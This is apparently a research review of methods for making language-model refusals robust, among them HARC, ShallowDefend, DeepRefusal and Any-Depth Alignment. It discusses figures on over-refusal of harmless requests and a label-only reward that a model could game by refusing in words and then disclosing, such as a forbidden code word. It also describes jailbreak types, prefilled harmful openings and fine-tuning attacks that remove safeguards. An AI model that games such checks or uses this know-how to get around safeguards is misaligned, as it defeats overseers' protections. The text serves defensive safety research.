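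A measure close to this already exists in work on steering. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, push a model towards refusing at the start of its answer and increasingly towards constructive alternatives as it continues. They define:

leakage rate = unsafe answers that offer an alternative / all answers that offer an alternative

If a model offered alternatives in 80 of 100 answers and four of those 80 were unsafe, the leakage rate would be 5%. The researchers separately count answers that both refuse and offer an alternative, but they don't give a leakage rate for that group. That rate would show how often the alternatives that accompany refusals are unsafe.

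*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) gives some reason to expect leaks in safe completions. It varies the user's apparent intent across a set of prompts while keeping the task the same. Some models gave unsafe answers even when they stayed abstract, and some changed their behaviour after a minor rewording. Others didn't recognise that a request called for limits, or didn't keep to those limits as they wrote. In this last case the withholding is incomplete, but the benchmark groups prompts by intent and doesn't isolate answers that open with a refusal.

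### Giving the reason without the phrase

Safe-completion training lets a model withhold harmful detail without a set refusal phrase, but it changes too much at once to show whether the phrase was useful. *Refuse without Refusal* isolates the phrase's effect better. The researchers fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. They rewrote each refusal to contain only the refusal phrase, only the reason, or both, and also moved the phrase to different places in the answer. The table gives the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered in pairs of benchmarks.

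| Safety answers in training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase only | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% |
| Reason only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |
| Phrase, then reason | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| Phrase in the middle of the reason | 3%, 3% | 58%, 52% |
| Reason, then phrase | 2%, 4% | 60%, 54% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 4%, 5% | 80%, 72% |

The harmless requests sounded harmful, as in "How do I blow up a balloon?" Putting the phrase first made the model refuse many more of these requests but barely changed how often it helped with harmful ones. A reason that named the requested act, such as counterfeiting money, worked better than a general warning about "such a request".

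On four harder benchmarks, which included adversarial prompts, the model trained on the phrase alone complied 25% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the model trained on reasons and 21% for the one trained on both. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 27%, 15% and 16%. So adding the phrase to reasons didn't make either model comply less often.

The phrase-only models may have done worse partly because their training answers were much shorter. The researchers tested this by cutting each reason to one sentence, which made the average answer about as long as a refusal phrase. Models trained on these short reasons still answered more harmless requests than the phrase-only models. But the researchers didn't run this test on the harder benchmarks, so answer length could explain some of the difference there.

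Further experiments suggest that much of the over-refusal comes from having a fixed opening, regardless of its wording. When every safety answer began with "Thank you for asking!" followed by the reason, the model answered only 44% and 46% of the harmless requests on the two benchmarks. Using 15 different refusal phrases raised the rate to 55% on both, still lower than the rate from training on reasons alone.

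A model can also learn to associate the phrase with a single word in the request. The researchers added the phrase only to the roughly 50 training answers whose requests contained "shoot". The model then answered 72% of harmless requests containing "shoot", down from 88% when no training answer had the phrase. It answered requests containing "drug", "kill" or "steal" about as often as before, but answered fewer containing "money".

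Training can therefore teach a model to withhold content without a set refusal phrase, though perhaps only through ordinary continuation. Using a set phrase can also make the model refuse more often for the wrong reasons.

The study didn't force the models to begin with a refusal, but its scoring gives some indirect evidence of how often they complied after refusing. The judge for harmful requests counted an answer as compliance if it refused and then offered even generic suggestions. The Llama model trained on the phrase followed by the reason complied with only 2% of direct harmful requests, so it refused and then complied at most 2% of the time. This limit applies to small, newly trained models and direct requests.

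### Committing to a decision first

Ma and colleagues take a different view of shallow alignment. If the opening of an answer largely determines the rest, they argue, it should contain an explicit decision instead of a refusal phrase. In their ShallowDefend format, where the decision is a label such as COMPLY or REFUSE, an answer about the code word might read:

- Assessment: the user wants a word that the operator has forbidden me to share.
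- Decision: REFUSE
- Response: I can't share that.

The training data mixes conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns with an equal number of harmless conversations. In one version of the reward, a simple rule gives the model 1 if it has written some reply and its last label correctly identifies the conversation as harmful or harmless, and 0 otherwise. In the other version, a judge model scores the reply itself, and the model being trained may also choose a SAFE-REDIRECT label.

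The rule rewards the decision without checking the content, so "Decision: REFUSE" followed by "The code word is heron" would earn the full reward. Ma and colleagues argue that such mismatches would lower their safety scores, because the judge in the evaluation scores only the reply. The table shows the share of safe replies across five sets of multi-turn attacks and the share of harmless XSTest requests that were refused.

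| Model | Llama-3.1-8B, safe | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless refused | Qwen3-8B, safe | Qwen3-8B, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 46.1% | 7.2% |
| COMPLY/REFUSE format, no training | 66.3% | 8.0% | 71.8% | 14.8% |
| Reward for the label | 90.4% | 20.4% | 93.4% | 26.4% |
| Reward for the reply | 92.9% | 21.6% | 87.6% | 16.8% |

Rewarding the label worked about as well as rewarding the reply, though both increased over-refusal. Removing the decision line did much more damage than removing the assessment, and it left Llama less safe than the original model on human-written attacks. Updating the model only on the text up to the decision, not the reply, still made its replies safer. This is good evidence that in this format the decision strongly influences what the model withholds.

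*AUDITPLAN* warns, however, that its weighted-sum reward can produce plausible plans that are only weakly tied to the answers that follow. For ShallowDefend, software could reduce this risk by blocking the reply whenever the label is REFUSE, which would enforce the refusal without relying on the model to withhold the text.

ShallowDefend comes closest to the experiment that work on refusing openings lacks. On the last turns of 104 harmful conversations, Ma and colleagues set the model's decision to REFUSE and let it write the reply. Every reply was safe, even from models that had the new format but no extra training. With only 104 conversations, a failure rate of up to about 3% could have gone unnoticed. The fixed text was a label, and the system prompt included an instruction to keep the reply consistent with it, so fixing an opening such as "I can't help with that" might have a weaker effect.

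The researchers also set the decision label to COMPLY before the models wrote their replies. The models with no extra training then mostly gave harmful replies, but the trained ones remained much safer and often withheld the harmful content despite the label. Training had therefore changed the reply as well as the label, even when the reward checked only the label.

In a harder test, the researchers fixed a REFUSE decision and then added the first tokens of a harmful reply, to resemble a response that has refused and begun to comply. Without training, a handful of harmful tokens removed most of the protection the decision had given. Trained Llama models often resisted short harmful openings, but the benefit declined as the openings grew longer. Training helped Qwen3 only slightly. Because the researchers supplied the harmful words, this test measures whether a model returns to its refusal,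 not how often it abandons one on its own.

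## Training that links the recognition of harm to refusal

Training on the content of answers rewards good answers without specifying how the model should produce them internally. Other researchers change the model's internal state more directly, so that it refuses when it recognises harm.

This approach can only work if the model recognises the harm. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates can't distinguish a model that missed the harm from one that recognised it and didn't act on it. A model that misses the harm needs more or better safety data, while one that recognises it but doesn't act on it needs a fix to how it uses that recognition. The researchers tried to tell the two cases apart with a probe, but withdrew the attempt.

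### How HARC works

Chua and colleagues, a team at Microsoft and two Chinese universities, published a method called HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) in July 2026. They had previously measured harmfulness and refusal directions in prompts and answers, and found that adversarial prompts disrupt the two signals in different ways. Giving the model a persona suppressed only the refusal signal, rewording the request suppressed only the harm signal, and disguising the request as code suppressed both. They reasoned that if the two signals always rose together, an attack would have to suppress both to succeed.

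HARC leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones, about 1% of the model's size. At a chosen layer, it measures two cosines. One, p_harm, is between the harmfulness direction and the model's state at the last token of the instruction. The other, p_ref, is between the refusal direction and the state at the template token that follows. The loss on the prompt is:

harmful request: max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

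harmless request: max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

Each part is a hinge loss, which is zero when the cosine is on the right side of a threshold and grows steadily on the wrong side. HARC applies the same formulas to the answer, using the model's average state over the first 32 tokens and the directions computed from answers.

The total loss also includes the KL divergence between the original and the trained model on harmless answers, which keeps ordinary behaviour from changing. A further term trains the model to write refusals such as "I'm sorry..." to harmful requests:

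loss = prompt hinges + answer hinges + 10 × KL divergence + refusal-text loss

Chua and colleagues gave the KL term the largest weight because fine-tuning easily damages a model's general abilities.

Suppose a batch contains one harmful and one harmless request, and HARC is training a single layer. The cosines below are invented.

| Text | p_harm | p_ref | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, prompt | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 |
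| Harmful request, answer | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 |
| Harmless request, prompt | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 |
| Harmless request, answer | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The prompt hinges average 0.35 over the two requests, and the answer hinges average 0.05. If the KL divergence is 0.02 and the refusal-text loss is 0.5, the total loss is 0.35 + 0.05 + 10 × 0.02 + 0.5 = 1.10. The model already represents the harmful prompt as harmful, so the hinges on that prompt push up only the refusal signal. On the harmless prompt, they push the refusal signal down.

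HARC chooses layers where harmfulness and refusal are well separated, but where each concept has a similar direction in the prompt and the answer:

layer score = (1 − |cosine of harm and refusal in the prompt|) × (1 − |cosine of harm and refusal in the answer|) × |cosine of the two harm directions| × |cosine of the two refusal directions|

If those cosines were 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7, the score would be 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.35. Training starts with the two best layers and gradually extends to four. The four were layers 25 to 28 in Llama-3.1-8B and layers 21 to 24 in Qwen2.5-7B.

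As training changes the model's internal states, the original directions fit them less well, so every 200 steps HARC computes fresh directions and blends them into the old ones with a weight of 0.3. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* shows the danger of a fixed target, using a harmfulness probe as the training signal. When the probe was kept frozen, the models learned to shift their states past its threshold and still wrote mostly harmful answers. In the two-number example from the start, the probe labelled scores above 4.5 "guarded". Lowering the guarded scores of 7.2 and 6.8 by 3 would put both below that threshold, though they would still be higher than the ordinary scores of 2.2 and 1.8. Retraining the probe during fine-tuning cut harmful answers substantially.

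### What HARC changed

Chua and colleagues tested HARC on four kinds of adversarial prompt, with 100 harmful requests for each. They compared it with several other methods:

- supervised fine-tuning on the same data
- DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers
- Circuit Breakers, which pushes the model's internal states on harmful text away from their original values
- RepBend, which bends those states along learned safety directions
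- CAST, which adds a refusal direction during use when a condition is met

GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 (declines or redirects) to 5 (fully complies). The paper's "attack success rate" is the average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a value of 0.092 doesn't mean that 9.2% of attacks succeeded. The table also gives the share of harmless XSTest requests that each model refused and its average score on five tests of ability.

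| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: attack score | Harmless refused | Ability | Qwen2.5-7B: attack score | Harmless refused | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.668 | 0.632 | 9.1% | 0.714 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.647 | 0.257 | 33.9% | 0.630 |
| DPO | 0.067 | 48.8% | 0.645 | 0.324 | 16.5% | 0.703 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.666 | 0.509 | 5.7% | 0.701 |
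| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.551 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.462 |
| CAST | 0.355 | 28.3% | 0.559 | 0.589 | 12.6% | 0.698 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.670 | 0.133 | 2.6% | 0.717 |
| HARC, then DPO | 0.015 | 10.0% | 0.660 | 0.260 | 5.7% | 0.711 |

HARC lowered the average attack score from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama, a factor of 4.67, and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen, a factor of 4.75. On the original scale, the average rating fell from 2.72 to 1.37 in Llama and from 3.53 to 1.53 in Qwen. Some other methods reached lower attack scores but made the models refuse many more harmless requests. On CoCoNot, a second test of over-refusal, the refusal rate with HARC rose slightly in Llama, from 7.4% to 8.1%, and fell in Qwen, from 9.4% to 4.2%.

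The comparison with RepBend is weak. Chua and colleagues had to write their own version of it, and the Qwen model trained with it refused every harmless request, which looks more like a failed training run than a fair test of the method. In Llama, Circuit Breakers came fairly close to HARC's results.

Removing parts of the loss shows which parts produced the improvement. These attack scores cover three of the four kinds of adversarial prompt.

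| Training | Llama: attack score | Harmless refused | Qwen: attack score | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 0.180 | 23.9% | 0.312 | 33.9% |
| Refusal text and KL | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
| The same, plus prompt hinges | 0.120 | 3.9% | 0.147 | 5.7% |
| The same, plus answer hinges | 0.113 | 7.8% | 0.217 | 10.4% |
| All of HARC | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

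Most of the reduction in over-refusal, compared with ordinary fine-tuning, came with the KL term. The hinges then roughly halved the attack score. The answer hinges added little protection beyond the prompt hinges, and in Qwen the full method had a slightly worse attack score than prompt hinges alone. The answer hinges mainly reduced refusals of harmless requests, although in Llama the difference from prompt hinges alone was only about one request.

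The advantage in over-refusal disappeared in larger models. In Llama-3.1-70B, HARC cut the attack score from 0.618 to 0.064, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.8% to 6.5% on XSTest and from 2.0% to 7.4% on CoCoNot. In Qwen2.5-72B, the attack score fell from 0.523 to 0.148, while these refusals rose from 0.4% to 3.5% on XSTest and from 2.7% to 14.8% on CoCoNot.

Requests disguised as code remained the hardest to stop in all four models. The training data may have contained few or no requests of this kind, so the loss hardly ever acted on them. Chua and colleagues suggest instead that the loss has almost no gradient on such requests because the model's state is nearly perpendicular to both directions. That explanation is less likely, because a cosine is most sensitive to small changes in the state when the state is perpendicular to the direction, so the gradient would be largest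 there.

### Whether HARC couples the signals

HARC raises the two cosines separately on harmful requests and lowers them separately on harmless ones. This trains the signals to occur together, but the loss doesn't require one to depend on the other, despite what the word "coupling" suggests. In the invented batch, the refusal part of the loss on the harmful prompt is 0.4 because p_ref is 0.1, and it would still be 0.4 if p_harm were 0 or 0.9.

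A model could satisfy this loss by computing its refusal signal from its harm signal, or by computing both independently from the words of the request. If an adversarial prompt hid only the harm signal, the first kind of model would lose its refusal signal too, while the second might keep it. Making refusal depend on recognising harm would therefore help when a model recognises harm without acting on it, but not when an attack prevents the model from recognising harm.

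The order of computation also limits what HARC can link. Attention in each layer operates on the output of earlier layers, so the refusal signal at layer 27 can't depend on the harm signal at an earlier token in that same layer, though it could depend on the one at layer 25. HARC trains both layers, but its loss has no term for a connection between them.

Chua and colleagues offer two results as evidence that the method works as intended. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were more closely aligned in the trained layers and in later ones. Two of the three kinds of adversarial prompt the team examined also activated both signals, much as plain harmful requests do. The same results would appear if the two signals merely occurred together, since each direction comes from a difference between harmful and harmless examples.

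Researchers could test whether refusal depends on harm recognition by weakening the harm signal in an early layer and measuring how much the refusal signal falls in later layers, before and after HARC. The comparison with the original model is necessary because some dependence evidently exists without HARC. Zhao and colleagues had already made ordinary models refuse by adding a harmfulness direction. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) examines attention as the carrier of harm recognition and the MLPs as the parts that write evidence for refusal, which suggests looking for a stronger link in the MLPs. If HARC strengthened the link, the same harm signal reaching an MLP should produce more refusal signal than before.

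Chua and colleagues also didn't test a version with hinges for refusal but none for harm. If that version worked equally well, the gains would come from a stronger refusal signal, and raising the harm signal would be unnecessary.

A strong link between recognising harm and refusing could have a drawback that the over-refusal tests don't fully measure. A content moderator may need a model to recognise that a message is harmful and still answer questions about it. Zhao and colleagues' judgement-flipping test, in which the model has to answer "Certainly" when a request could cause harm, would be a useful check. If a HARC model declined to answer or said "No" when the request was harmful, it would have become worse at reporting what it recognises.

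### Changes to the weights

HARC's threat model covers people who can only send prompts to the model, not those who can change its weights, as anyone can with an open model. In one test, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a HARC-protected Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples. After about 160 examples, it behaved like the original unprotected model. Ordinary refusal training failed after about the same number, while Circuit Breakers still gave some protection until about 400. Chua and colleagues attribute HARC's fragility to how narrowly it changes the model, which also helps preserve the model's other abilities.

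The test doesn't show whether fine-tuning erased the harm signal or disconnected it from refusal. Tian and colleagues found that harm remained easy to detect inside other models after harmful fine-tuning. If the same is true of HARC models, fine-tuning has left recognition intact and broken the link that HARC was meant to strengthen. Applying a new harmfulness probe to the fine-tuned model would help show which explanation is right.

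*RefusalGuard* (2026) is meant to preserve the link between recognizing harm and refusing during later fine-tuning. It identifies the directions relevant to refusal in the original model, then adds a loss that preserves them during fine-tuning. The researchers tested it with only ten harmful examples, and separately with harmless maths problems. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could use this method, but it doesn't protect against someone who has the weights and fine-tunes them without the extra loss.

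The choice of measure can also affect which defence looks best after fine-tuning. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) compares three defences that refused every harmful prompt before an attack on the weights. After the attack, one method refused 50% of the prompts and another 20%, but OpenAI's moderation tool rated the second method's content safest, with a score of 0.315. On a separate harm score, the method that refused more did better. So the results don't clearly show that refusal rates and content safety diverged.

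### Changing the weights by formula

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VA*, similarly find that a model's decision to answer and its judgement that a request is safe lie along nearly perpendicular directions. Their method locates both directions at each layer with a linear classifier, chooses the layers most relevant to safety, and calculates the smallest weight changes that align the two directions. It repeats the calculation as needed but requires no gradient training.

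A simplified example shows how changing weights can create a real dependence. Suppose a layer receives a safety score s and a willingness to answer w, and passes w on unchanged. After an edit, it instead computes:

new willingness = 0.2w + 0.8s

For a request with s = −1 and w = 1, the layer used to output a willingness of 1. It now outputs −0.6, and changing s alone would change that value. HARC's loss contains no comparable rule connecting the two signals.

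Zhang, Wang and colleagues say that their method makes willingness to answer "causally dependent" on the safety assessment. The edit could create this dependence within a layer, but later layers might weaken it or restore the old decision. On 12 models, the method achieved an F1 score 11.45% higher than the best alternative and preserved 95.92% of the models' usefulness. These figures show that the method reduced errors, but they don't show why. Changing only the safety signal in an edited model and observing whether it answers would test the dependence directly.

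Even if refusal does depend on the model's judgement of harm, the model's safety is limited by the accuracy of that judgement. If the model mistakes a disguised request for a safe one, aligning its willingness with its judgement will make it more willing to help.

### Refusing when the usual signal is missing

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, describe a method called DeepRefusal that trains a model to refuse even when its refusal signal is disrupted. They first compute the refusal direction in the usual way. During fine-tuning, they remove it from the model's state at randomly chosen layers and tokens, while still training the model to write a refusal:

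new state = state − Q × M × (part of the state along the refusal direction)

Q is 1 if the layer is selected, M is 1 if the token at that layer is selected, and each is 0 otherwise. Both have the same probability of being 1, so if that probability were 0.5, the method would remove the direction a quarter of the time. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, much like the recovery examples from Qi and colleagues.

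The removal imitates the effect of adversarial prompts inside the model, without requiring a large collection of them. Xie and colleagues report that DeepRefusal reduced attack success by about 95% across four model families and six kinds of attack, with little loss of ability.

DeepRefusal trains the model to find other ways to refuse when the usual one fails, rather than tying refusal to one harm signal. Recognition of harm could contribute to any of them. But the training removes the same refusal direction throughout, because Xie and colleagues found that updating the direction as the model changed was too unstable. The model could therefore learn to represent refusal along a new direction that training never disrupts. Removing the old direction would then have little effect, so a fair test should also remove a direction computed from the trained model.

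In the study of harmfulness probes, researchers trained models on the harm signal without teaching them a refusal phrase, and the result was different. The models started without a working refusal mechanism, either because the researchers had removed it or because they never had one. After training with a regularly updated probe, the models gave fewer harmful answers but seldom declined explicitly. Instead, they reinterpreted harmful requests as innocent or changed the subject. A newly trained probe could still detect harm at every layer.

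The probe study is better evidence than most that training can increase withholding without teaching the refusal phrase. It still doesn't establish that the two are controlled separately, because its models had no working refusal mechanism that training could have left unchanged. HARC includes a loss for the refusal text, so we can't tell from its results whether linking harm and refusal would have produced the phrase by itself.

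### Checking the answer as the model writes

Any-Depth Alignment links the recognition of harm to refusal while the model is in use, without changing its weights. Zhang and colleagues found that the formatting tokens at the start of a model's turn prompt it to reassess what it has written. In one version of the method, software pauses the answer at intervals, for instance every 100 tokens, inserts these formatting tokens and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens on a separate branch. If the branch contains a refusal, the software stops the answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the branch and lets the answer continue.

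The other version applies a probe to the model's state at the inserted tokens and stops the answer if the probe detects harm. This makes stopping depend explicitly on the probe's reading, whatever the model would have written next. When answers began with long harmful passages, this version stopped nearly 100% of them at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. It also cut the success rate of adversarial prompts from more than 50% to less than 3%.

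A DeepSeek model often failed to refuse when the software let it write a separate branch, but the probe still detected the harm almost every time. Outside software can therefore link the detection of harm to refusal when the model itself lacks that link.

Zhang and colleagues report that the method also kept working after further fine-tuning that undid HARC. But someone running their own copy of a model can switch the check off. If a service shows words to the user as the model writes them, a check every 100 tokens could also come too late to stop a short disclosure, such as "I can't share that. Now, the code word is heron." To prevent this, the service would have to hold back each stretch of text until the model had passed the check.

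### Safety from refusing everything

A method that makes a model refuse almost everything can also appear to link harm to refusal. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked this problem while training Mistral-7B with R2D2. This method trains a model to refuse adversarial prompts and repeatedly updates those prompts to keep them difficult.

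At each checkpoint, they replayed a fixed set of adversarial prompts and measured how often the model refused XSTest's safe requests. At three checkpoints, they also generated new adversarial prompts aimed at that version of the model. Three people rated the model's answers to 60 harmless requests.

| Training step | Success of fixed attacks | Success of new attacks | Safe requests refused | Clearly helpful answers to harmless requests |
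|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | Not tested | 100% | Not reported |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 15.0% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 25.0% |

At step 50, none of the attacks succeeded, but the model also refused every safe request. By step 500, over-refusal had fallen to about 23%, while the success rate of the fixed attacks had risen to 25%. The new attacks succeeded far more often, so the fixed ones made the later model look safer than it was. Chua and colleagues haven't tested HARC against attacks designed around its training method, so it could have a similar weakness despite its good scores.

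Ordinary fine-tuning didn't avoid the trade-off. At step 500, a version of Mistral trained on general conversations refused only 7.6% of safe requests, but the fixed attacks succeeded 57.8% of the time.

Lan and colleagues also tracked the direction that best controlled refusal without greatly changing the model's behaviour on safe prompts. In the R2D2 model, it stayed near layer 24 through step 100 and moved to layer 0 by step 250. Refusal didn't spread over many more directions. How far the directions rotated didn't predict safety, since by step 500 they had rotated further in the ordinary fine-tuned model, which was easier to attack.

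Removing a small group of these directions at step 500 reduced the success of fixed attacks from 25% to 0%, but it also raised refusals of safe requests from 22.8% to 96.8% and reduced clearly helpful answers from 25% to 3.3%. At step 50, removing directions in the same way ended refusals of safe requests, but every output was empty or nonsensical. Someone who only counted refusal phrases would have wrongly concluded that over-refusal was fixed.

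These results come from one 7B model and one random seed, so they don't show that every method has the same trade-off. HARC reduced both attack success and over-refusal in its two smaller models. But *The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening* found a related difficulty in repeated rounds of attack and retraining. The researchers varied the share of harmless training data, and no share they tried produced a model that passed their tests of direct safety, over-refusal and resistance to unfamiliar attacks all at once.

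The Mistral result also suggests caution in measuring coupling by the angle between a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. If a model refuses harmful and harmless requests alike, a refusal direction computed as the difference between its average states on the two doesn't capture the difference between refusing and helping, and may mostly reflect harm. The two directions could then look closely coupled because the model refuses everything.

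### Tests that are still missing

None of the four papers, HARC, LLM-VA, DeepRefusal and Any-Depth Alignment, appears to measure how often models decline in words and then provide the content, or decline while making a tool call. HARC's instructions for judging over-refusal count a response that hedges and then helps as compliance, but Chua and colleagues applied them only to harmless requests. Their scale for harmful requests runs from declining, the lowest rating, to complying "without deviation", the highest, and has no clear rating for a response that both declines and complies.

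HARC might do little about a refusal that later turns into help. Its answer hinges use an average over the first 32 tokens, so a strong refusal signal in the opening could offset a weak one soon afterwards, and later tokens don't count. The training data also pairs harmful requests with refusals, so the answer hinges seem to act mostly on the model's states while it is refusing, rather than while it is starting to disclose something.

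HARC might reduce harmful tool calls as well as harmful text, because it strengthens the refusal signal before the model writes anything. But Pan and colleagues found that tool descriptions weaken this signal, and HARC's training conversations don't appear to include any tools.

Other researchers could run both tests now, because Chua and colleagues have released the trained weights for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Nawal and colleagues' tool experiment included models of the same families and sizes. Researchers could repeat that experiment with and without HARC, recording the written reply and the tool call separately, to see whether the training affects the models' actions as well as their words. They could also start the same models' answers with "I can't help with that" and score everything that follows, to see whether the training keeps harmful content out after the refusal phrase.
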